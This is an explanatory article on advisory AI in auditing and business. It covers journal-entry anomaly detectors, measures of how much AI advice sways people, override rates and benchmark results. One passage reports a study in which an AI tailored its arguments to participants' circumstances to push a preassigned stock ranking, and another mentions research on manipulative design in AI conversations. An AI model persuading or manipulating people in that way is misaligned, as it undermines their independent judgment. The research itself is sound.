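# AI that shapes options but leaves the final decision to people, in business and auditing

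## What it means for a machine to shape a decision it does not make

Auditors, banks and many other businesses use software that sorts their work before they start on it. One program marks unusual payments, another ranks cases by risk, and others estimate a property's value or cut four hundred job applications down to ten. Such software is an advisory system, which means that it flags, ranks, estimates or recommends, while a person reviews the output, makes the final decision and signs it. Its influence is easy to underrate because the person who signs was free to decide otherwise.

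The main questions are how much the system's output changes what the person decides, and who is accountable when the decision turns out badly. Auditing is a good place to study both because auditors work under written standards, record their reasons and face inspection by regulators.

### The stages of an audit

In a financial statement audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they are free from material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. Many countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which the board's standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), describes as high but not absolute.

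The work starts with risk assessment. The team learns how the company earns its money and how its controls work, and it discusses how somebody inside could commit fraud and hide it. Based on those risks, the team decides which accounts and months to examine, and which items out of the thousands or millions on record. It then tests the items, for instance by comparing an invoice with a contract and a delivery note.

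Some figures in a company's accounts, such as the value of a brand or the share of customers who will never pay, are management's estimates, with no invoice to check them against. The auditor therefore weighs the method and assumptions, checks how earlier estimates turned out, and considers whether the judgments are consistently optimistic or consistently cautious. Near the end of the audit, the team compares the accounts as a whole with what it has learned about the company and decides whether it has enough evidence before the partner in charge signs the opinion.

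### Journal entries, and why auditors must test them

Companies build their accounts from journal entries. Each entry records one event in the general ledger, the company's master record, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, sometimes split over several lines. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) generated an artificial ledger for a trader in garden tools. Its lines recorded an account, an amount, a debit or credit mark, a tax rate, the user who posted the line, the document date, the posting date and the date when it was keyed in.

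Most of this is routine, but somebody senior can also type an entry in by hand. As ICAEW's *Efficient journals testing* points out, it may be hard to change prices in the sales system or get round the controls in the warehouse, but a person with authority to post a journal can alter the accounts much more easily. Auditors call this management override of controls. For example, a finance director who is short of a profit target might debit a little-used receivables account and credit revenue on the last evening of the year, even though no customer is involved.

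For that reason the IAASB requires auditors to test journal entries however they assess the risk. The auditor must ask the people involved in financial reporting about unusual activity, obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, select entries from the end of the period, and decide whether to test the rest of the year too. This duty predates the revised text, which applies to periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

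American auditors have a similar duty. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff paper from the US audit regulator, lists typical marks of a fraudulent entry: a seldom-used account, a user who does not normally post, a late posting with little or no description, and a round number. PCAOB staff still find many deficiencies when they inspect firms that audit smaller companies. Some audit teams had set criteria for suspicious entries and then tested none of the entries that met them.

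Marks like these are easy to turn into software rules, but the rules flag too many entries. One of the four rules that Gronewald and colleagues applied flagged the 1,000 largest postings in a ledger of 51,076 entries. A team with time to read only a hundred needs a way to rank them.

### Where software enters

Software can contribute to a decision at every stage before a person signs off on it. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) on Investigating Exceptions and Relevance of Performance Materiality* (2023) gives an example from risk assessment. A chart of monthly sales by product line shows higher sales in some months than the auditor expected. The auditor asks the sales director, learns that a new bonus plan rewarded sales of certain lines, and raises the assessed risk of fictitious sales.

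The UK Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *AI in audit* (2025) describes a hypothetical firm that uses a tool to select journals for follow-up. The tool scores every journal by how unusual it looks beside the others, and the team follows up those above a threshold. In testing, matching routines compare orders, deliveries and invoices line by line, and ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* mentions a tool that reviews contracts for work on revenue. Estimates can come from a model or a spreadsheet macro. Newer "agentic" tools carry out several steps toward a goal with some autonomy, and the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* accepts that they can perform whole audit procedures under human oversight. The person overseeing such a tool may then see a finding drawn from documents that a junior colleague would once have read. A person still signs off the audit, and a statement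 in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* names firms and "Responsible Individuals" as accountable for audit quality.

A bank's system for flagging suspicious payments also limits which cases people decide on. HSBC uses AI to monitor about 1.2 billion transactions a month for signs of financial crime, according to a second-hand account by the accounting firm PKF on Mondaq, and many of the alerts were false alarms that people had to review. If such a system flagged only one payment in 100,000, analysts would still face 12,000 cases a month. They decide freely about each case in the queue but never see the rest, just as a recruiter given a shortlist of ten chooses only among those ten.

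### Attention, options and anchoring

An advisory system can influence a decision through attention, options or anchoring. These are worth treating separately because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

When an AI model flags some entries for a closer look, it directs the reviewer's time toward those entries and away from others before the reviewer has judged any of them. The FRC notes that the model in its example looks for entries that are unusual relative to the rest, so it may treat postings to an odd account as normal if someone makes them consistently. The hypothetical firm also runs fixed rules to catch such entries. Without those rules, even a careful reviewer of the flagged entries would have had no reason to consider the ones the model missed.

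Software can shape the option set, the range of choices it shows or permits, by removing some choices or making them harder to select. For example, a tool that calculates materiality, the size above which a misstatement matters, may pick a benchmark such as profit or revenue from the client's industry and apply a preset percentage. The IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) observes that such a tool may ask for an explanation only when the auditor changes the preset. The alternatives remain available, but choosing them takes more work. The board's remedy is to make the auditor justify the preset as well. Other systems remove choices entirely, as when a recruiter cannot pick an applicant whom the software left off the shortlist.

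Anchoring can influence a person even when they have the evidence and the full range of choices. ACCA describes it as judging information by reference to an initial "anchor", and Internal Auditor's *Building a better auditor* gives the example of an early estimate of financial performance that influences an auditor's later assessments. Suppose software estimates a client's bad debts at $4.0 million. An auditor who would have reached $5.0 million alone sees that figure first and settles on $4.4 million. If the auditor had written down $5.0 million before seeing the software's estimate, the disagreement would at least have been visible.

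One screen can do more than one of these things. The preset materiality percentage takes the least effort to choose, and the auditor sees it before thinking of another number.

### One ledger of 100,000 entries

Suppose a company has 100,000 journal entries in the year and its audit team can read 100 of them. That 100 is the review budget, *k*. An advisory system gives every entry an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the pattern the model has learned as normal, and the team reads the 100 entries with the highest scores. Nobody reads the entry ranked 101st or the one ranked 100,000th, however different their scores.

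Now let ten of the entries be fraudulent, three of them in the top 100 and seven below. The team can find three at most. More generally, if *m* fraudulent entries rank within the top *k*, and the reviewers recognize a fraction *d* of the frauds they read, they find

*d* × *m*.

Training, suspicion and more time per entry can raise *d*, but never above 1. Raising *m* requires changing the ranking or enlarging the budget, so "a human reviews the results" is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

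Drawing the 100 entries at random would catch far fewer frauds than the ranking does. A team would find 0.01 frauds on average (10 × 100/100,000), or one in every hundred such audits, compared with three from the ranked list. How well real detectors rank has to be tested. But a ranking tends to miss the same kinds of entry year after year, at every client where the firm runs the same tool, while random selection misses entries without a pattern. A finance director who learns which entries score low can keep fraudulent ones from being selected. The IAASB already requires auditors to build some unpredictability into their choice of procedures, which reduces this risk.

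The 99,900 entries remain part of the audit. The IAASB explains that a tool's result does not require auditors to follow up on items it did not single out, but they still need sufficient evidence about the whole population, from tests elsewhere in the audit or from separate procedures. The ranking determines whether anyone looks at an entry itself, but a bank's confirmation of a balance might still expose a false entry that nobody read.

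A firm can also replace the fixed budget with a threshold and follow up every entry above it, as in the FRC's example. Workload can still influence the choice of threshold. The IAASB rules out adjusting a tool's parameters merely to reduce the work; a team short of time should revise its plan. PCAOB staff have seen firms require consultation when a team does not test every entry the tool identified. This is a sensible safeguard for entries above the threshold, but it does not cover those below it.

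Reviewers can sometimes find problems in entries a tool did not flag by asking why it flagged others. In a hypothetical example from the FRC, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for journals with that description at that time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct, so it asks about the journals with the same description that the tool had passed as normal. Those transactions turn out to be genuine, but someone had recorded their descriptions wrongly. This method would miss a fraud in an unflagged entry that does not resemble any flagged one.

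### Trusting a system too much or too little

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, or failing to check what it did not flag. A team over-relies if it stops at entry 100 in the tool's ranking even though a bookkeeper has mentioned strange postings in March that the tool ranked low. The IAASB uses the word more widely, for any excessive dependence, including on a tool that the auditor does not understand. Its example is a macro for valuing intangible assets that one team borrows from another and cannot explain. An inspector has good reason to object to this even though the macro may well be right, but an experimenter who wants to count mistakes needs the narrower meaning.

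Automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) stress in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can persist in the face of contradictory information, as it does in the IAASB's illustration. An auditor takes lumber costs from the client's own costing system and sees that they are much higher than last year's, but remembers colleagues saying in a team discussion that lumber prices were falling. Because the client had the system developed specifically to track these costs, the auditor concludes that it must be correct and does not investigate the discrepancy. People can also over-rely on a machine without this bias, for example because they face a deadline.

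Under-reliance, the opposite error, means rejecting or discounting the system when it is right. Suppose a tool flags a December 31 credit to revenue for a sale that never happened. The auditor has just cleared sixty false alarms and clears this one in the same minute.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. An auditor shows this aversion if they would raise an estimated loss by $2 million on the advice of the firm's valuation specialist, but by only $1 million when software gives the same figure. Algorithm aversion does not always lead to under-reliance, because discounting the software's figure can reduce the auditor's error if that figure is wrong.

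The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) quotes a definition of professional skepticism that combines "a questioning mind", alertness to signs of misstatement and a critical assessment of the evidence. In an example from the IAASB's technology guidance, the auditor of a garden center has a journal tool with 50 standard routines, one of which picks out weekend entries. The auditor works out with a more experienced colleague that weekend entries mean little at a shop that opens on weekends, and remembers that the center closes in December and January. Revenue in those months would be strange, so the auditor writes a new routine to find it. The software helps the auditor, who draws on knowledge of the business to question what it looks for.

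Skepticism and algorithm aversion can look the same, since both lead an auditor to override the software. Justified trust and automation bias also look alike, because in both the auditor accepts its output. A reviewer cannot tell which is present if the audit file records only the flag and the decision. The reviewer would also need to know the right answer, or what the auditor would have decided without the system.

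## How influence on a human choice is measured

To find out what a person would have decided without the system, researchers can use the judge-advisor design, in which the person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists were using this design in the 1990s to study how people take advice from each other. It works the same way when the advisor is software.

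### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose an auditor thinks a client should write down its inventory by $4 million. The firm's software estimates $10 million, and the auditor settles on $7 million. The auditor has moved $3 million out of a possible $6 million, so the weight given to the software's estimate is 0.5.

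A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if they move away from the advice, perhaps because they suspect the software of bias, and exceeds 1 if they move past it. When the first answer equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the gap between them is small, even a modest change can produce a large weight. An auditor who starts at $9.9 million, sees advice of $10 million and ends at $10.2 million gets a weight of 3 for a change of only $300,000.

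Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that clipping can pull the average toward the middle and hide how far people moved. One alternative divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If an auditor's first answer is $4 million and the advice is $10 million, a final answer of $5.5 million scores 0.25, and so does a final answer of $1 million.

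Rankings need a different measure because an auditor who reorders a list of risky clients has no single number to compare. For lists of three items, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, added up how many places each item was from its position in the AI's ranking. If the AI recommends A, B, C, someone who starts with B, A, C is two places away. If they end at A, B, C, they have moved the full distance to the AI's ranking and score 1.

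A high weight does not prove over-reliance. If the advice is independent of the person's first answer and about equally accurate, moving halfway toward it is sensible, but people moved only about 30% of the way on average in the research that Rosbach and colleagues summarize. Whether the move helped depends on the right answer. If the inventory adjustment should have been $9 million, the auditor who moved from $4 million to $7 million cut the error from $5 million to $2 million. If it should have been $4.5 million, the same move increased the error from $0.5 million to $2.5 million.

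Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their accuracy overall, and its estimates influenced their final ones nearly as much as their own first estimates did. But the experts also replaced correct assessments with wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more common. The experts' estimates would probably have changed after two weeks even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show by how much.

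### Accepting right advice and wrong advice

Many audit decisions are yes or no, such as whether to follow up on an entry or clear it. The simplest measure of the machine's influence is how often the person's final answer matches its advice, but this includes cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. A better measure is the switch fraction, which takes only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice and calculates the share in which they changed it to match.

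In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured both how often people's final answers matched an AI's and how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Crowdworkers in Japan answered, saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and answered again. When the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend and a single AI gave advice, the final answers matched the AI's in 80% of cases, but participants switched in only 33% of the cases where they had first disagreed.

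As *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out, measures based on switching need no correct answer, which makes them useful for accounting estimates that nobody can check for years. For the same reason they cannot separate good switches from bad ones. Where the right answer is known, researchers split the switch fraction in two:

- HR, the hit rate, is the share of right advice that people accept when their own first answer was wrong.
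- FAR, the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong advice that they accept when their own first answer was right.

FAR measures how often a person accepts wrong advice, not the share of a tool's flags that are false alarms. An ideal reviewer would have an HR of 1 and a FAR of 0. In Tsuchiya and Baba's task of guessing a person's income from a profile, participants with a single AI advisor could barely tell right advice from wrong, accepting 59% of the right advice (HR) and 51% of the wrong advice (FAR).

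Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turn these rates into a formula for the accuracy of a person with a machine advisor. Let pH be the share of cases that the person gets right alone, and pAI the share that the machine gets right. Then

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR.

The first term covers cases where the person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and keeps their answer even though the machine's is wrong. The third covers cases where the person is wrong and switches to the machine's correct answer.

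In an example with 1,000 cases, the person alone is right 70% of the time (pH = 0.70) and the machine alone 80% (pAI = 0.80), with HR = 0.6 and FAR = 0.5. These values are close to what Tsuchiya and Baba saw in the income task. Both are right in 560 cases. Only the machine is right in 240, and the person accepts its answer in 144 of them (HR). Only the person is right in 140, and the person wrongly accepts the machine's answer in 70 of them (FAR) and keeps the correct answer in the other 70. Both are wrong in the remaining 60. The final decision is therefore right in 774 cases, an accuracy of 0.774. This is better than the person alone (0.700) but worse than the machine alone (0.800), because the person stopped 70 of the machine's errors but rejected 96 of its correct answers. With the same FAR, HR would have to exceed about 0.71 for the review to improve on the machine's accuracy.

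The formula holds only if the person's errors and the machine's are independent, meaning that the machine is no more likely to fail on cases the person finds hard than on others. Berger and colleagues assume this for simplicity, along with the assumption that nobody abandons an answer the machine agrees with. Independence is doubtful in auditing, where the reviewer and the tool may look for the same textbook signs of fraud. In the extreme case, the person gets wrong every case that the machine gets wrong, so they never catch its errors, however carefully they review. Then 700 cases are right from the start, the person accepts 60 of the 100 that only the machine got right, and the total falls to 760.

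### Independent aggregation

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which people get no advice from the AI. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. With the figures above and a second person who is also right 70% of the time, accuracy would be 82.6%, and 380 of the 1,000 cases would go to the second person.

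The test used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest, but none came from accounting. The tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the datasets were pooled. Four of the datasets also included versions in which the AI explained its advice. The tree beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

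Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it in only 34% of those cases, while independent tiebreakers reached the same answer in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Advised people kept their own answer in 80% of those cases, but tiebreakers sided with the first person in only 47%. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the gain outweighed the loss.

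The gap between 71% and 47% is also evidence that human and AI errors were not independent. If they had been, tiebreakers would have been right about equally often in both situations. Instead, the cases the AI got wrong tended to mislead people too.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tiebreaker by pairing up the answers of people who had judged the same cases alone. A real tiebreaker who knows that the first two disagree might behave differently. The method also adds considerable work, because a tiebreaker is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and somebody has to judge every case unaided. An audit team can do that for twenty difficult estimates but not for 100,000 journal entries, so the method doesn't help with entries that a ranking hides from the auditors.

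The same data show that people can fail in two ways, by judging advice badly or by accepting too much or too little of it. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, puts a number on each:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The second, c, is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

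The reviewer in the example, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, has a d′ of 0.25 and a c of −0.13. The average rates in the ten datasets, 0.34 and 0.20, give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. A person with those average rates is better at judging advice than the reviewer, but would get only 754 of the same 1,000 cases right, compared with the reviewer's 774. This person rejects too much advice from a machine that is more accurate than they are, so training them to be more suspicious would make the results worse.

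Accuracy can also stay the same while the mix of errors changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design that recommended an answer with one built around hypotheses, in an online experiment with 290 people. Performance was identical, but the people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they decided and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. This could matter a great deal in an audit, because a missed fraud and a needless query to the client each count as one error but cost very different amounts.

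### What the first answer changes

These before-and-after measures all require a first answer, which people at work often don't give. An auditor who opens a ranked list of journal entries sees the scores before forming their own view of the entries. Asking for a view first changes the task, because the auditor has to look at the evidence and may then feel bound to their first answer. Both effects would tend to reduce the influence of the advice, so the judge-advisor design may understate the same software's influence in an office where people see its output first.

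The order in which people see information can affect their opinions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 Americans descriptions of four products, followed by an AI-written summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, randomizing which came first. The summary influenced opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position.

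Random assignment removes the need for a first answer. Researchers show the advice to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare the final answers. Suppose auditors without the software propose an average adjustment of $5 million, and those who see its figure of $10 million propose an average of $7 million. If the groups are large enough, the $2 million difference is the average effect of seeing the figure. Researchers still can't tell what any particular auditor would have proposed otherwise, and opposite effects on different auditors can cancel out in the average. Researchers can also combine the two designs, or randomize the form of the advice to compare one format with another.

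Comparing groups can also reveal effects that a compulsory first answer would hide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Among people with access to the AI, willingness to say "I don't know" almost vanished, even when the advice appeared without their asking for it. Compared with people without the AI, they answered more questions, were right about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident.

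Accuracy fell partly because of which questions were chosen, and an AI that was usually right would have done less harm. The loss of "I don't know" answers is more worrying for auditing. An auditor who cannot tell whether an estimate is reasonable should ask for more evidence, but may no longer feel the need to if the software gives a plausible figure. Paying people for right answers and penalizing them for wrong ones restored some of their reluctance to answer, but far from all of it.

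### One signal under two names

Random assignment can also show whether people react to what the advice says or to where it comes from. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this in a survey of 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each physician read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection. The physician then saw a positive or negative signal and estimated the probability again. For some physicians the signal came from a hypothetical AI tool, and for others from a dipstick, the quick urine test they use every day.

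The physicians learned that their signal had a sensitivity of 80% (it detects 80% of infections) and a specificity of 60% (it correctly clears 60% of patients without one). The figures were the same for the AI and the dipstick. Physicians who considered only accuracy should have responded equally to both, so the researchers could detect a difference in response without knowing which of the imaginary patients was ill.

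Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Part of this difference came from physicians who hardly reacted. In the AI group, 34.1% moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. These physicians did not differ noticeably from the others in prescribing quality, but their clinics tended to use less technology.

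Probability theory can be used to calculate how much the physicians should have changed their estimates. A physician who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one, because at these levels of accuracy a negative result is more informative. The physicians accounted for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI, they raised their estimates by about the right amount after a positive result but lowered them too little after a negative one, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

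In a second part of the survey, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick result redundant. They still gave the two results as much combined weight as physicians who learned that the results were independent. An auditor would make the same mistake by treating a high anomaly score and a round amount as two separate warnings when the round amount had contributed to the score.

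The experiment compared the AI with a familiar test, not with a person giving the same advice, so the 41% does not isolate algorithm aversion. Physicians may have been wary of the AI because it was new to them, and the experiment cannot separate that from a dislike of machines. Physicians who disregarded the tool tended to mention general skepticism or its lack of transparency. Doubts about the signal's stated accuracy are a less likely explanation, since physicians responded more strongly when the stated accuracy was higher.

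### Asking people how much the machine influenced them

The easiest way to measure influence is to ask people about it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes the question "How much did the AI influence your decisions?", answered on a five-point scale. An audit firm could put that question to its staff every month, but recent experiments suggest that the answers would be a poor guide to what the staff actually did.

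Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues said customer reviews were more helpful than the AI's summary, and often underestimated how much the summary had changed their opinions. This is suggestive at best, since people can find a source unhelpful and still know that it swayed them. Tsuchiya and Baba asked more directly whether people had felt pressure from the AI. In their main study, the answers were associated with actual switching in only one of nine groups, but each group had only about 30 people, so only a fairly strong association would have been detected.

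Rahman and colleagues had 240 people with investing experience rank three drug companies' stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and any order was defensible. When it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances, such as their job or household, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Yet participants' ratings of how right, intelligent or trustworthy the AI was did not detectably change, so a firm that surveyed its staff about their trust in a tool would have missed the effect.

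These participants' average rating of the AI's influence on them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further toward it, partly because they had more room to move, but they did not report feeling significantly more influenced. They also considered the AI's ranking less correct than other participants did.

Self-reports carry some information about influence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI were more likely to follow its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, which means stated reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative design in AI conversations, however, one intervention during the conversation made participants comply less often, but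 they did not report being any more aware of the manipulation.

### Why the override rate misleads

Firms that use advisory systems rarely record a person's answer before showing the advice, or have a comparison group that works without it. They do log which flags their staff accept and dismiss, so they can calculate the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people reject. This rate is not reliable evidence of automation bias when it is low, or of healthy independence or distrust of the tool when it is high.

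Suppose a company has 100,000 journal entries, 200 of them wrong. A tool flags 1,000 entries, including 120 of the errors. One reviewer examines all 1,000, accepts the 120 errors and correctly dismisses the other 880, for an override rate of 88%. A second reviewer, given the same flags, accepts 60 real errors and 60 false alarms and dismisses the rest. This reviewer's override rate is also 88%, but 60 of the dismissed entries are real errors.

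| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors accepted | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms accepted | 0 | 60 |
| Real errors dismissed | 0 | 60 |
| False alarms dismissed | 880 | 820 |
| Override rate | 88% | 88% |
| Errors among unflagged entries | 80 | 80 |

Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if one of them misses half of the errors on the list. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* avoids this problem by counting four outcomes separately: following the AI when it is right, following it when it is wrong, overriding it when it is wrong, and overriding it when it is right. A firm could do something similar by having a colleague re-examine a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

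The 80 errors in the bottom row would still be missing, because the tool never flagged them and reviewers had nothing to accept or override. The first reviewer made no mistakes, but the audit still missed 40% of the errors. Testing detectors in advance can show which kinds of anomaly they tend not to flag. During a live audit, somebody has to check entries that the tool passed.

A random sample is the obvious way to do this, but it has to be large. There are 80 errors among 99,000 unflagged entries, or about one in 1,240. The chance that a sample of *n* entries contains none of them is roughly

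(1 − 80/99,000)ⁿ,

and this falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,700. The team would have to read nearly four times as many entries as the tool flagged for a 95% chance of meeting even one error. A sample of 100 has a chance of about 8%. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes an error on reading it. If they recognize only half, the sample has to double.

A small sample with no errors therefore gives little reassurance. If a team checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged entries and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged entries are wrong, which in this ledger could still mean more than 900 errors. Small samples are better for detecting when a tool misses errors on a large scale. If 2% of the unflagged entries were wrong, checking 150 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

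## Tests of what anomaly detectors put in front of an auditor

The errors a tool leaves unflagged usually depend on how it represents an entry and what it treats as unusual, so researchers plant known anomalies in a ledger and check where the tool ranks each kind. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) did this with nine detectors and five ledgers in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*. As far as they know, nobody had previously asked which kinds of anomaly a review list of fixed length contains.

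### From a ledger to a ranked list

Most detectors for journal entries work without examples of fraud, because real misstatements are rare and almost nobody has labeled them. They learn what entries in one company's ledger usually look like and give the highest anomaly scores to the ones that differ most from that pattern.

The detector first turns each entry into a row of numbers. Amounts need only rescaling. Account codes are names rather than quantities, since account 4930 is not "more" than account 1200. The usual method, called one-hot encoding, therefore gives every account its own column, with a 1 if the entry uses that account and a 0 if it doesn't. This produces wide tables. In *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) encoded a year of entries from a real company, which turned eight fields into 401 columns.

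The detector then needs some idea of normal. An autoencoder, the type of neural network that Schreyer and colleagues built on, compresses each row into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the row from them. In their network, all 401 columns had to pass through a bottleneck of two numbers. With so little room, the network learns to rebuild common patterns and makes mistakes on unusual rows. The size of the mistake is the reconstruction error, which can serve as the anomaly score:

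error = (1/K) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where K is the number of columns, xⱼ the actual value in column j and x̂ⱼ the rebuilt one. Suppose Alice posts nearly all of a company's rent. If Bob posts it once, the network may still rebuild the row with Alice as the user, and the mismatch in the two users' columns raises the score.

Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, also compresses the table, but uses only straight-line relationships between columns. It finds the few directions in which the rows vary most. The version in the 2026 benchmark scores a row by its distances to those directions, giving more weight to directions that explain less of the variation. This score isn't strictly a reconstruction error, but Gronewald and colleagues group PCA with the autoencoders because it reacts to similar things.

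A nearest-neighbor detector measures how far each row lies from the others, without compressing the data. In the benchmark, the anomaly score was the distance to the fifth-nearest row, so an entry with five close look-alikes gets a low score, however wrong it is. If somebody posted six identical fraudulent entries, each would have five others at distance zero and get the lowest possible score.

Whichever method produced the scores, the software sorts the entries from highest to lowest and the auditor reads the first *k*.

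Schreyer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of anomaly that such a list might contain. A "global" anomaly has a rare value in a single field, such as an account that hardly anyone uses. A "local" anomaly combines ordinary values in an unusual way, such as two busy accounts that don't normally appear together. Auditors and forensic accountants told the researchers that global anomalies are often mere errors. Local anomalies are harder to detect, and they carry more risk of fraud because people who commit fraud try to imitate regular activity.

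### Counting hits and counting kinds

The standard way to score a review list is precision at *k* (P@k), the share of the first *k* entries that are anomalies. If 30 of the first 100 entries are anomalies, P@100 is 0.30. The score is the same whether those 30 are all late postings or a mix of ten late postings, ten odd amounts and ten strange accounts, although an auditor would learn about more risks from the mix.

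Type coverage (TC@k) is the number of kinds of anomaly that appear at least once in the first *k* entries of a list. It shows whether those entries miss a kind altogether, but not how many anomalies of each kind they include.

The benchmark introduced fair-share type recall (FSR@k) as a compromise. It divides the review budget equally among the kinds of anomaly. If a kind has too few anomalies to use its share, the unused places go in equal parts to the other kinds. This gives each kind *t* a cap, cₜ, and hits beyond the cap earn nothing. With T kinds and fₜ hits of kind *t* in the first *k* entries,

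FSR@k = (1/T) Σ min(fₜ, cₜ) / cₜ.

Suppose a ledger contains 60 late postings, 10 odd amounts and 5 strange accounts, and the auditor can read 30 entries. Equal shares would be 10 entries of each kind. There are only 5 strange accounts, so their cap is 5, which leaves 12.5 for each of the other two kinds. There are only 10 odd amounts, so their cap is 10, which leaves 15 for the late postings.

A list of 30 late postings has a precision of 100%, but its fair-share score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33 because it fills the cap for only one of the three types of anomaly. A list with 10 late postings, 5 odd amounts, 3 strange accounts and 12 false alarms has a lower precision, 60%, but a higher fair-share score, (10/15 + 5/10 + 3/5)/3 = 0.59.

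The equal weights are a convention. An audit team worried mainly about late postings could reasonably prefer the first list, or use the formula with unequal weights based on its own risk assessment.

### Ninety-eight hits of one kind

Four of the five ledgers in the benchmark came from real companies, through the German accounting software provider DATEV, and held between 3,461 and 279,975 postings. The researchers altered 1.5% of the postings in each to create five kinds of anomaly:

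- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that occurs nowhere else in the ledger
- a contra account (the account on the other side of the posting) that occurs nowhere else
- a pair of familiar accounts that never otherwise occur together.

On the largest ledger, PCA and two kinds of autoencoder each ranked an average of 98 anomalies in the top 100. On average, at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to an unseen account. An auditor who read all 100 entries would have learned almost nothing about the other four types of anomaly, which made up 3,864 of the 4,200 planted anomalies.

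The encoding causes this as much as the detectors do. Each unseen account gets its own column, which only one posting uses, so patterns in the rest of the ledger don't help a model predict it. Rescaling makes this worse for PCA. The software scales every column to a standard deviation of 1. A column with a single 1 among 279,975 rows starts with a standard deviation of about 0.0019, so rescaling turns that 1 into roughly 529. The ledger contained 336 of these postings, more than enough to fill 100 places.

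Unseen contra accounts are the same sort of anomaly, but all nine detectors missed nearly all of them. The largest ledger had 12,359 contra accounts, and the encoding gave columns only to the 20 most common. It described each of the others by how often it occurred, so a made-up contra account looked like any genuine one used only once. Even on the small ledgers, where 100 places could have held every such posting, the best detector found only 15% of them.

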